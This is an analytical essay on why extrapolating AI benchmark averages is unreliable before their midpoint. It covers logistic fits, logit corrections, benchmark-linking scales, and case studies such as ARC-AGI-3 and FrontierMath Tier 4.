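Extending a rising benchmark average requires guessing about tasks the models can't yet do, because the mix of tasks determines when its growth starts to slow. The scores so far contain little information about those tasks. Before the midpoint, an exponential, a straight line and an S-curve that is about to flatten can all fit the scores.

### Five curves through the same scores

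In an invented example, the best model scores 1.8%, 2.9%, 4.7%, 7.6% and 11.9% in successive years. These scores lie exactly on a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, shown in the first row of the table. The other rows show four more curves that fit the scores closely, and how each one continues.

| Curve | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
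| Logistic, ceiling 100% | 1.8% | 2.9% | 4.7% | 7.6% | 11.9% | 18.2% | 26.9% | 50.0% |
| Logistic, ceiling 40% | 1.8% | 3.0% | 5.0% | 7.9% | 11.9% | 17.0% | 22.4% | 31.7% |
| Logistic, ceiling 25% | 1.8% | 3.1% | 5.2% | 8.2% | 11.9% | 15.7% | 18.9% | 22.9% |
| Exponential | 1.8% | 2.9% | 4.6% | 7.4% | 11.9% | 19.1% | 30.7% | 79.0% |
| Straight line | 0.8% | 3.3% | 5.8% | 8.3% | 10.8% | 13.3% | 15.8% | 20.7% |

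On a test with 500 independent questions, every curve is within two standard errors of every score. Their forecasts range from 13% to 19% one year beyond the data, and from 21% to 79% four years beyond it.

Faulty questions rarely spoil three quarters of a benchmark, but an average score can still behave as if its ceiling were 25%. This can happen when a quarter of the weight is on tasks nearly within reach and the rest is on much harder ones.

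Sandberg and colleagues trace the problem to the damping term, which hardly slows the early part of the curve whatever the ceiling is. Forecasters can therefore estimate the growth rate from early data, but almost nothing else. Sandberg and colleagues also construct S-curves with no damping until the halfway point. Two such curves with ceilings of 1 and 5 are identical until they reach 0.5, so a forecaster could not distinguish them even with perfect data from before that point.

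Fitting software still returns an answer, but Sandberg and colleagues found that early fits usually err by placing the turning point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. In their simulated epidemic, the estimated turning point kept moving later along with the forecast date until the epidemic reached its real turning point. Similarly, forecasters predicted an imminent peak in oil production for decades while production kept rising.

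Collecting more early data does little to improve a forecast. In a numerical experiment, *Trying to fit a logistic curve* (2025) found that fitting the curve to points from before its midpoint may fail completely or give very wide error estimates. Adding more of these early points didn't make the failed fits work, and a few points spread along the curve were more useful than many at one end.

### What a known ceiling is worth

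For a single logistic task, benchmark forecasters have an advantage over people forecasting oil production because they know accuracy can't exceed 100%. If a model scores 4.7% one year and 11.9% the next, the logit has risen by one unit and must rise two more to reach the midpoint, which will take two years at that rate. With 500 independent questions, the standard error of that estimate is about 0.6 years.

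For an average over tasks of different difficulty, the same calculation gives a date that is too early. Every task's curve starts out nearly exponential with growth rate k, so the average does too, no matter how far apart the difficulties are. The spread of difficulties slows the average's later rise through the middle of its range, but the early growth rate doesn't reflect this.

The even mix of ten tasks from the earlier example scored 2.8% in year 0 and 12.8% in year 1. A logistic curve through those two scores reaches 50% in year 2.2 and 90% in year 3.5. The actual benchmark score reaches those levels in years 3.0 and 5.2. The forecast for 90% is more than a year and a half too early, even though the forecaster has the right ceiling and perfect data, and ability rises steadily.

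Knowing the growth rate doesn't clearly solve the problem either. Sandberg and colleagues drew five noisy points from the early part of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, and repeated this 500 times. Their average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. An average near 1 is not good evidence that the method works, because they had assumed beforehand that every ceiling between 0 and 2 was equally likely, which gives an average estimate of exactly 1 without any data. They also warn that the estimate from a single trial is far more uncertain than the average.

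### Finnveden's forecasts from GPT-3 to GPT-4

Finnveden knew about this difficulty when he extrapolated the scores of OpenAI's eight GPT-3 models in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*. He grouped the benchmarks into eleven categories, rescaled each one between its floor and ceiling, and plotted the results against the logarithm of each model's loss on text held out from training. Plotting them against model size would have been misleading, because OpenAI had trained all eight models on the same 300 billion tokens. This was more data than was efficient for the small models, so they looked disproportionately good, and a trend against size would have understated the gains from scaling up properly.

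Most categories had risen in a fairly straight line. With noisy data and few points past the midpoint, Finnveden thought it hard to say when the curves would bend, so he extended them in two ways:

- Straight lines, which he expected to be too optimistic about when scores would pass 90%, because progress should slow before then. He didn't extend arithmetic, word unscrambling or ANLI this way, since they were clearly not on straight trends.
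- Sigmoids running from 0% to 100% with a midpoint at 50%, which he considered the more sensible middle guess. He thought they were more likely to be too low than too high, because the data still looked straight and might stay that way until 80% or 90%. He left out only ANLI.

He called his view of the likely errors "really just speculation". From the two sets of curves, he judged that reaching near-maximum performance would take at least a thousandfold increase in compute. If developers simply kept scaling up the same kind of model, he thought an increase of 100,000 to a million times would more likely than not be enough.

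The first test came in April 2022, when Finnveden's *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* compared Google's results for PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, with the sigmoids he had fitted to the GPT-3 models alone. The *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* series continued in 2023 with PaLM-2 and GPT-4.

| Model | Above trend | On trend | Below trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM and PaLM-2 | SuperGLUE | Common-sense reasoning, reading comprehension | Filling in or completing text, Winograd (pronouns), question answering |
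| GPT-4 | ARC (school science) | HellaSwag (everyday events) | WinoGrande (pronouns), DROP (reading and arithmetic) |

PaLM's average score was "amusingly right-on-trend", in Finnveden's words, and GPT-4's was also on trend. PaLM-2's was close to the trend, but he relied on a press leak for its size and training data, and his high estimate of its compute was more than three times his low one. PaLM's ANLI score rose impressively, which he found unsurprising for a task at the start of its S-curve.

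These results support the forecasts less than they appear to. The averages were on trend partly because misses in opposite directions cancelled out, and Finnveden called the weights used in them totally arbitrary. Training methods had also improved since GPT-3, so a new model should arguably have beaten the old trend rather than just matched it. The GPT-4 comparison used only four of more than twenty benchmarks, all four almost saturated, and Finnveden had refitted the curves to include PaLM.

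The horizontal axis also changed. By 2023 the Chinchilla scaling law had replaced the one behind the original forecast, and it implied faster progress for the same compute. The later comparisons are therefore a better test of the link between loss and accuracy than of the 2020 estimates of the compute needed for a given score. They also mostly concern categories that were already climbing steadily with GPT-3, so they provide little evidence about forecasting a curve from its flat beginning.

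### Would a broken power law do better?

Ethan Caballero objected that sigmoids don't accurately extrapolate the performance of neural networks. His alternative is the formula that Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*. With a single break, it is

error = a + b x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here x is the quantity that grows, such as training data or compute, and a is the lowest error the system can reach. Well before the break at x = d, the error above a falls as a power law with exponent c₀. Well after it, the exponent is c₀ + c₁. The constant f determines how gradual the change is. The curve can therefore have differently shaped ends, whereas a logistic curve leaves its floor in the same way as it approaches its ceiling.

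Caballero and colleagues fitted this formula and four others to results at smaller scales, then compared how well each predicted results at larger scales. Their formula was the most accurate on 69% of the image-classification tasks and 75% of the language tasks. The second-best formula was the most accurate on 14% and 10%, respectively.

None of the competing formulas was a plain logistic curve, but one becomes a logistic curve in log x when its extra constant equals 1. It was best on 14% of the image tasks and none of the language tasks. This is only indirect evidence against sigmoids, because a plain logistic curve has fewer constants to estimate and might have extrapolated better.

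Far below the break, x/d is close to zero and the whole bracket is close to 1, so c₁, d and f have almost no effect on the formula's output. Data from that region alone isn't enough to estimate where the break is or how steep the curve will be after it. Caballero and colleagues encountered this limit with four-digit addition, where performance starts to improve much faster at around 415 training examples. They could extrapolate the curve accurately only if they had some results from models trained on at least 720 examples.

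In his reply, Finnveden said that, as he understood the method, a forecaster would plot the remaining distance to the maximum on logarithmic axes, find the last stretch of points that formed a straight line, and extend it. He worried that his data were much too noisy for that. A curve with one break has six constants, and he had eight GPT-3 models. He suggested fitting a power law only to scores above about 50%. If that worked better than a sigmoid, he reasoned, the speed at which models rise above the guessing level might not indicate how quickly they approach the maximum, which he found plausible.

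### Forecasting agents through a measure of general capability

Forecasters can also work in two steps, first extending a trend in general capability and then converting the predicted capability into a benchmark score. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach with fitting a sigmoid that predicts scores directly from release date or training compute.

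Pimpale and colleagues measured capability in two ways: with a single score derived from several benchmarks, similar to the one Ruan and colleagues used, and with the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. Among the leading models, both measures rose almost in a straight line with date and with log compute. They extended these lines, then converted capability into accuracy using a sigmoid fitted to weaker models as well.

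To test the six methods, they sorted 38 models by release date, fitted each method to the earlier models and predicted the scores of the later ones. The table gives the typical error for the leading models, in percentage points.

| Route to the benchmark score | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sigmoid | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the combined benchmark score | 10.5 | 8.2 |

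The two-step method cut the error by about a third when it started from the combined score and release dates, but it did worst of all when it started from compute and went through Elo. The test included few leading models, and some test periods lasted only two months, so small differences in the table mean little.

Pimpale and colleagues then forecast performance on three benchmarks for AI agents from release dates and Elo ratings. They distinguished between a simple set-up with a few basic tools and the best published set-ups.

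| Benchmark | Simple set-up, January 2026 | Best set-up, January 2026 | Milestone | Expected date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 54% | 87% | 90%, best set-up | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% | 90%, best set-up | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.73 | – | 1.0, the expert baseline | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

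The interval is narrowest for the software benchmark, where the best published set-up using Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already scored 62%, past the midpoint. It is widest for RE-Bench, where the researchers had scores for only eight models and had to assume a ceiling of 1.67. Every interval extends further after the central estimate than before it, so a long delay was more plausible than an equally early arrival.

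On the software benchmark, the choice of set-up changed the forecast by 33 points, far more than the typical error in the tests on past data. Those tests are also weak evidence for the accuracy of forecasts ten months ahead. Pimpale and colleagues thought their forecasts might be too conservative because they didn't account for models that do better by using more computation on each answer.

### Does a given amount of compute keep buying the same score?

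A forecaster who can predict compute still needs the relation between compute and accuracy to hold. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does. Models with the same pretraining compute can score very differently depending on how developers refine them afterwards, so the researchers looked at the upper edge of the range of scores. For each benchmark, they fitted a sigmoid in log compute that 98% of models should fall on or below.

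Researchers divided models from a public leaderboard into four periods, the last ending in March 2025. For each period, they fitted a sigmoid boundary meant to have 98% of models on or below it, then checked it against the next period's models. The share of new models on or below the sigmoid differed from 98% by an average of 2.2 percentage points. The average difference was 2.4 points for a more flexible curve and 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

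This is a forgiving measure. If 96% of new models fall on or below the boundary instead of the intended 98%, the error is only two percentage points, even though twice as many models exceed the boundary as should. The measure also ignores how far they exceed it. On a second measure, which includes the size of the misses, the sigmoid did as well as the flexible curve, while the flat line did about a quarter worse.

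The boundary stayed within two points of its target on four of the six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. It moved most on a set of difficult mathematics problems, where new models beat the old boundary more often than they should have. Zhang and colleagues also tested about 2,400 more models, released up to March 2026. The old boundaries still held for most benchmarks. The main exception was again mathematics, where the boundary had risen mostly for models trained with a lot of compute.

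In a separate model of size and time, the estimated attainable score for language models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% in mathematics and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro between the start and end of the data. The MMLU-Pro rise doesn't necessarily contradict the stable boundary, because a model of fixed size can use more compute by training on more text.

Zhang and colleagues tested each boundary only at amounts of compute that both periods covered, explicitly to avoid extrapolation. Their results therefore support a forecast of what a familiar amount of compute will achieve next year, at least outside mathematics. They don't show that the sigmoid extends to amounts of compute that nobody has used yet.

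### What early scores can settle

Before the midpoint, a forecaster can estimate the current growth rate and, if ability keeps rising steadily, the next score or two. To estimate the ceiling, the date of the midpoint or the date of saturation, the forecaster needs other information. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating an early estimate of an unknown ceiling as a lower bound, and an early turning point only as a sign that the real one may not have arrived yet. This caution applies especially to the sigmoid fitted to METR's time horizons, which have no known ceiling.

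The uncertainty can shrink quickly once the curves separate. In the five-curve example, the logistic curves with ceilings of 25% and 100% differ by eight percentage points in year 6, or about four standard errors on a 500-question test. By then, though, the lower curve is three quarters of the way to its ceiling. Forecasting is easier from then on, which is why *EdgeBench* could closely predict the second half of a run from the first.

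Results for individual tasks can improve a forecast earlier than the average score can. An average of 12% might mean that models have mastered a few tasks and score zero on many others, or that they solve a large number of tasks about one time in eight. In the first case, the zeros don't show whether the next tasks are slightly or far out of reach. In the second, the average is probably close to a steep climb.

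## Putting scores on a scale without a ceiling

To compare an early gain in score with a late one, an analyst can convert the scores to a scale that has no floor or ceiling. The usual choice is the logit, ln(p/(1 − p)) for a score p between 0 and 1, which turns a logistic curve into a straight line. The line is exactly straight for a single logistic task but only approximately straight for a benchmark average, where the conversion can itself introduce acceleration.

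### The logit correction

The first step is to rescale the accuracy between the task's floor and ceiling, which gives a value r from 0 to 1. The second is to take the logit of r:

ln(r / (1 − r)) = k(x − b)

The right-hand side is linear in ability x, so equal gains in logits on this task mean equal gains in ability. If the logit gains grow over time, ability is accelerating.

Taking logits of raw accuracy without first rescaling it for the guessing floor and any ceiling distorts the trend. Suppose ability on a four-option question rises by one logit a year, so that the rescaled accuracy goes from 5% to 12%, 27% and 50%. The raw accuracies are 29%, 34%, 45% and 62.5%, and their logits rise by 0.25, 0.47 and 0.70. This apparent acceleration comes entirely from the guessing floor. Ignoring a ceiling below 100% has the opposite effect, because the raw logits flatten as the score approaches it.

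The correction also magnifies errors. A small change in a score p changes the logit by about 1/(p(1 − p)) times as much. One percentage point changes it by about 0.04 at a score of 50%, 0.2 at 5% and 1.0 at 1%. A score of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite logit.

Averaging benchmark scores creates a further problem, because the logit of an average is not the average of the logits. Suppose a model scores 99% on one task and 50% on another. The average of the two logits is 2.3, but the logit of the average score, 74.5%, is only 1.07. If the model then gains one logit on each task, the logit of the average score rises by 0.77.

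The identity for the speed of an average, A′ = k[A(1 − A) − V], shows how large the distortion is. Dividing by A(1 − A) gives the speed of the logit:

k[1 − V / (A(1 − A))]

V is the variance of the accuracies across tasks. If every task had the same accuracy, V would be zero and the logit of the average would rise at the full rate k. The more the accuracies differ, the more slowly it rises. The table applies the conversion to the mostly hard mix of ten tasks from the earlier example, where each task's logit rises by 2 each year.

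| Year | Score | Gain in points | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | – | – |
| 1 | 8.0% | 6.4 | 1.65 |
| 2 | 23.1% | 15.1 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 47.2% | 24.1 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 76.0% | 28.8 | 1.27 |
| 5 | 94.6% | 18.6 | 1.72 |
| 6 | 99.2% | 4.6 | 1.95 |

The logits remove the apparent acceleration of the first four years, but they introduce another after year 3, when the models have mastered the easy tasks and their accuracies on the rest are rising toward the same level. An analyst who saw only the last three gains would conclude that progress was speeding up, although ability grew steadily. Averaging the logits of the individual tasks would avoid this, but it requires results for each task, and a single task at 0% or 100% makes the average infinite.

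### ARC-AGI-3, February to September 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a best score at release of 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* report the later records.

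| Model | Release date | Score | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | early February | 0.50% | −5.29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 30.16% | −0.84 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 62.7% | 0.52 |

The monthly rates are calculated from ARC Prize's published scores and the release dates. Scores rose by 5.3 points a month up to July and 24.2 points a month after it, a 4.5-fold increase in the rate. In logits, the monthly gain rose only from 0.8 to 1.0. Converting the scores to logits therefore removes nearly all the acceleration in these three results.

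ARC Prize doesn't calculate this score as a proportion of correct answers, so the logit may not suit it. For each level a model completes, the scorer divides a typical human's number of actions by the model's number and squares the result. In an example from ARC Prize, a model that takes 20 actions where the human baseline is 10 earns 25% for the level. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first gets one fifteenth of the weight and the last gets a third. The total score is the average over all games.

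A score can therefore rise because a model completes more levels or because it wastes fewer actions on the levels it completes. The threshold argument for a logistic curve covers only the first cause, which seems to matter more in practice. ARC Prize found that a frontier model that understands a game usually plays it about as efficiently as a person. It called this a more "binary-like pattern", having expected models to need many more actions than people even on the levels they solved. Under this pattern, the score behaves roughly like a weighted share of levels completed, so the logit is a reasonable rough correction.

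The logit is fragile at a score of 0.50%. ARC Prize tested these models on 55 private games. If each game had five levels, completing one first level at human efficiency would add 0.12 percentage points, so four such completions would account for almost the whole score. A fifth would raise the logit by 0.2. The designers accept that random play sometimes gets past a first level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that a change to the scoring rule in April raised scores by about half a point. An increase of half a point adds 0.7 logits for a model at 0.5%, but only 0.02 for a model at 50%.

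The near-steady growth also depends on which results go into the calculation. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a record of 1.5% around 1 June. Adding it splits the first interval in two and makes the monthly gains 0.3, 1.9 and 1.0 logits, so progress was slow in spring, much faster in early summer and slower again afterwards. The three-point calculation averages the first two rates, which hides the change between them.

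Other reasonable choices shift the result by less, but enough to reverse it. If the first interval starts in late March, when the benchmark came out, the monthly gain falls slightly, from 1.1 to 1.0 logits. ARC Prize tested Opus 5 only at its "High" reasoning setting, whereas Astra's 62.7% came from its "max" setting. At "high", Astra scored 54.8%, which brings the last gain down to 0.77 logits a month. (The two companies' settings share a name, but they needn't allow the same amount of reasoning.)

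The choice of harness, the software that connects a model to the games, affects the result by far the most. Astra's 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every developer. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which carries over the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. Using that figure would raise the last gain from 1.0 to almost 6 logits a month. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports OpenAI's objection that the Standard harness discards a model's reasoning after every action. That is a fair point about what the models can do, but a trend needs scores from the same test at both ends. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% because Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

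### FrontierMath Tier 4

The research-level tier of FrontierMath gives a different result. When Epoch AI released it in July 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini had the best score, 6.25%, according to Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*. That is three of the 48 scored problems. In May 2026 Google DeepMind claimed 48% for its AI co-mathematician, but Tech Jacks Solutions noted that nobody had independently verified the figure. In September GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 problems in a corrected set, or 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%.

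The gain averaged 4.2 points a month over the ten months to May and 12.4 points a month over the next four months to September, a threefold increase. The acceleration is greater in logits, where the monthly gain rose 3.6-fold, from 0.26 to 0.94.

Much of that comes from faulty questions. In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems across all the tiers. The corrected version followed in June. For Tier 4, Epoch repaired 12 problems and removed 7, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* puts the error rate of the old Tier 4 at 40%, which implies a ceiling of about 60%. The first two scores come from the old set, so they need dividing by that ceiling before anyone takes logits. They become 10% and 80%, and the increase in the monthly gain shrinks to 1.6-fold.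 The exact ceiling matters a great deal:

| Assumed ceiling of the old set | Logits a month to May 2026 | Logits a month from May to September | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.26 | 0.94 | 3.6 |
| 60% | 0.35 | 0.58 | 1.6 |
| 55% | 0.40 | 0.44 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.25 |

The acceleration would disappear if the ceiling were only six points lower than Epoch's figure implies. The ceiling could also be higher than implied, since a model can sometimes match a faulty answer key. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records an earlier repair in January 2026, when Epoch AI found a fault in one problem statement and reran only the models that had scored over 10%, so it didn't retest o4-mini.

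A single answer has a similar effect at the top end. If Astra had given 39 correct answers instead of 40, its logit would have been 3.0 instead of 3.7, and the ratio with a 60% ceiling would have been 1.1 instead of 1.6. A perfect score would make the gain infinite, and LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4* lists one for GPT-6.1 Sol, in a run by Epoch on 29 September.

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports an intermediate score of 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model available by March 2026. Adding this score shows when the gains sped up. Without a correction for the ceiling, scores rose by about 0.27 logits a month up to March, 0.2 from March to May and 0.94 after May, so the whole jump falls in the period when Epoch replaced the questions. With the 60% ceiling, the monthly gains rise more evenly, from 0.33 to 0.44 and 0.58.

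Steadily improving ability could produce even this gentler rise. Between May and September the score rose from the middle of its range almost to the top, and the logit of the ten-task average sped up over that same part of the range. The systems also differ, since o4-mini is a small general model and the co-mathematician was built for research mathematics. The FrontierMath results are consistent with a real acceleration but are weak evidence for one.

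### Many benchmarks on one scale

Any single benchmark gives useful readings for only a short time before its logits become unreliable. Ho and colleagues therefore link many benchmarks of different difficulty, so that a new one takes over as an old one runs out. Their model in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the capability of the AI model, D the difficulty of the benchmark and α the benchmark's slope. This is the single-task curve with a whole benchmark in place of the task. Ho and colleagues read α as a sign of how widely the difficulty of a benchmark's questions varies.

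Models that have taken more than one benchmark link those benchmarks on a common scale. In an invented example, an old and a new benchmark both have a slope of 1, and one model scores 90% on the old one and 20% on the new one. Its capability is 2.2 units above the old benchmark's difficulty and 1.4 below the new one's, so the new benchmark is 3.6 units harder. A second model has taken only the new benchmark and scores 60%, which puts it 0.4 units above that benchmark's difficulty and 4.0 above the old one's. Its predicted score on the old benchmark is therefore 98%.

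In reality the scores conflict, so the researchers used a least-squares fit, with a small penalty on extreme values, to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores closest to the actual ones. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They excluded models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models link the benchmarks poorly. The fit used no release dates or compute figures, so steady growth over time isn't built into the results.

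The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande, the easy pronoun test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

Epoch AI uses the same equation for its public Epoch Capabilities Index, with more data and different units. The index scores 264 models on a scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty. On WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, a model must gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, an older set of puzzles from the ARC series with a slope of 0.21, the same improvement takes about 13 points.

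Epoch now computes the index with a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each model. The fit handles extreme scores more carefully than the hand calculations above. Epoch raises scores below 0.1% to 0.1%, lowers scores above 99.9% to 99.9%, and requires each model to have at least four scores between 10% and 90%. The fit also assumes that the noise in a score is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the expected score. Measured in logits, that noise is five times as large at 99% as at 50%, so a near-perfect score is much weaker evidence of a model's capability than a middling one.

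Epoch AI recalculates everything when new results arrive. According to its *FAQ*, a model's value can change even if its own scores haven't. A bend in last year's trend may therefore look slightly different this year.

### How well the single scale holds up

Ho and colleagues tested whether the scale depended on their choice of benchmarks. They repeated the fit 100 times, leaving out a random subset of the benchmarks each time. The leading models' capability rose by a median of 0.54 units a year across these fits, compared with 0.55 with the full set, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64. Using a different benchmark as the anchor also made little difference.

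They also checked whether developers had tuned their models to the benchmarks they advertise. Capabilities were 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that a major developer had reported than on the others, a gap equal to between two and three months of progress at the usual rate. Random splits of the benchmarks often gave differences as large, so the result isn't good evidence of tuning, but the comparison used only 19 benchmarks and doesn't rule it out.

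Ho and colleagues also tested the curve itself by replacing the sigmoid with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. With this line, every point of score within a benchmark's range represents the same gain in capability. In cross-validation, which predicts scores left out of the fit, the straight line explained 86.8% of the variation and the sigmoid 86.4%. The sigmoid did slightly better on two other measures of fit, so the data don't show which curve is right.

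The choice of curve matters a great deal for a single benchmark. If ARC-AGI-3 followed a clipped line, the 4.5-fold increase in monthly points would mean that ability was growing 4.5 times as fast. The choice should matter much less with dozens of benchmarks, because most models have some scores in the middle of the range, where a line and a sigmoid are nearly the same. This is a better reason to combine benchmarks than any claim that the logistic curve is correct.

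But using benchmark averages brings back the problem of mixed tasks. The average score on a benchmark of mostly hard tasks doesn't follow a logistic curve in ability, even if every question does. If some benchmarks lean towards hard tasks and others towards easy ones, combining them may partly cancel the errors. The errors won't cancel if most benchmark authors select questions that current models fail, because the curves then bend in the same direction. Ho and colleagues used averages because many benchmarks don't publish results for each question, and they recommend modelling individual questions where possible.

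The method also tends to overestimate the difficulty of new benchmarks. While every model scores close to zero, the method predicts almost the same scores for a very hard benchmark with a low slope as for a moderately hard one with a high slope. It may then overrate the first model to do well on such a benchmark, until more results lower the difficulty estimate. That could look like a sudden advance at the frontier, where an analyst would look for acceleration.

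Finally, a single number doesn't capture specialisation, such as the Claude models' strength in coding and weakness with images. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by their colleague Greg Burnham, who found that this profile was the second main pattern in the scores and called it "Claudiness". If developers put more effort into coding while benchmark authors release more coding tests, the single number could rise faster without any broad improvement. It can also underrate a specialist, such as a model that excels at mathematics but does poorly on everything else.

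### Acceleration depends on the scale

Epoch's FAQ calls the index linear, meaning that a gain of ten points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. It adds that other things people care about needn't be linear in index points. The logistic formula is what makes the scale linear in this sense, and an equally good formula gives a different scale. Let y = e^x and B = e^b. Then

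1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − b))) = y^k / (y^k + B^k)

The two sides predict the same score for every model on every task. If x rises by one unit a year, y multiplies by 2.7 every year, so y's gains keep growing. Benchmark results can't determine whether x or y is the true ability.

For any smooth change of scale y = h(x), the acceleration over time is

y″ = h′(x) x″ + h″(x) (x′)²

The first term carries over the acceleration on the old scale. The second depends on how the new scale stretches the old one, and it can be positive or negative even when x″ is zero. As long as ability keeps rising, some choice of h will make it rise in a straight line.

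For example, Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale (C) predicts METR's time horizon fairly well, with the horizon in minutes given by exp(3.69C − 4.58). The table shows the time horizon that this formula implies, and the WinoGrande score that the model predicts, if capability grows by a steady 0.55 units a year.

| Year | Capability | Time horizon | WinoGrande score |
|---|---|---|---|
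| 0 | 1.00 | 0.4 minutes | 73.1% |
| 1 | 1.55 | 3 minutes | 82.5% |
| 2 | 2.10 | 24 minutes | 89.1% |
| 3 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 93.4% |

The same progress is correctly described as steady when measured in capability units, steeply accelerating when measured in minutes, and slowing when measured in WinoGrande points.

Some scales are still more useful than others. Epoch's scale has a meaning outside the benchmarks because capability on it seems to rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, so a steeper trend would mean that developers are multiplying compute faster or using it better. An employer deciding which jobs to give an AI system might care more about hours of human work, and on that scale steady growth in capability is already acceleration. Whatever the reason for choosing a scale, the choice is more convincing if the analyst made it before seeing the results, because choosing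 h afterwards is enough to create or remove an acceleration.

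## Telling a real acceleration from an apparent one

Once a scale for ability is chosen, the acceleration of a benchmark score splits exactly into two parts, one from the shape of the curve relating ability to score and one from acceleration in the models' ability. A single benchmark's score history isn't enough to separate them, but results on individual tasks and comparisons with other scales can help.

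### The two terms

Let x(t) be the ability of the best model at time t, so that its score is A(x(t)). By the chain rule, the score rises at a speed of A′(x) x′. Differentiating again gives its acceleration:

A″(x) (x′)² + A′(x) x″

Here x′ is the speed at which ability grows, and x″ is its acceleration. The first term is the apparent acceleration, which comes from the mix of tasks. The second term is the real acceleration, converted into points by the test's current sensitivity, A′.

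The table applies the split to the mostly hard mix of ten tasks from the earlier example. In every row, ability is growing by one unit a year, and that rate is rising by 0.2 units a year each year. The last three columns show the score's acceleration in points per year per year.

| Ability | Score | Apparent term | Real term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.1% | +9.1 | +4.0 | +13.1 |
| 3 | 47.2% | +5.7 | +5.6 | +11.3 |
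| 4 | 76.0% | −11.1 | +5.4 | −5.6 |

At a score of 23%, the test accounts for more than two thirds of the score's acceleration. At 76%, the test's contribution is negative and outweighs the models' real acceleration, so the score's growth slows even though the models are improving at an increasing rate.

The apparent term contains the square of ability's speed, so the two parts are not entirely separate. If that speed doubles once and then stays constant, x″ returns to zero, but the apparent term is four times as large as it would have been at the old speed.

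A score history gives only the sum of the two terms. An analyst can pick any smoothly rising path for ability and reproduce the scores exactly by setting the test curve A(x) to the score on the date when ability was x.

### Checks on the test

The first step is to keep the questions fixed. If maintainers replace some of them, A changes with the date as well as with ability, and the score's speed gains an extra term unrelated to the models. Changes of harness or reasoning setting have the same effect and are hard to avoid in a large collection of results. In the data that Ho and colleagues used, Epoch AI's own tests followed consistent set-ups, but results from outside sources generally did not. Release timing can also mislead, since companies that publish models more often can appear to be progressing faster. To guard against this, Epoch AI repeated its analysis with daily values interpolated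 between record-setting models.

Next, an analyst can check where each task is on its curve and calculate how the total score would change if ability grew steadily. In this invented example, three equally weighted groups of tasks have the same slope, and each group gains one logit from year 1 to year 2.

| Group | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3, same pace | Year 3, pace up by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
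| Hard | 2% | 5% | 12% | 18% |
| Medium | 5% | 12% | 27% | 38% |
| Easy | 27% | 50% | 73% | 82% |
| Average | 11.1% | 22.2% | 37.3% | 45.9% |

The average gained 11.1 points in the first interval. A gain of 15.1 points in the second could occur without any real acceleration, whereas a gain of 23.7 would mean that ability had grown 50% faster than in the first. If the groups' logits rose by very different amounts, the tasks might not share one scale. Epoch AI used a more thorough version of this method for its mathematics index, fitting an ability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each question across several tests.

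Scores also need correcting for floors and ceilings. An analyst who doesn't know the exact ceiling should try several plausible values, since a six-point difference in the ceiling was enough to remove the acceleration on FrontierMath's hardest tier.

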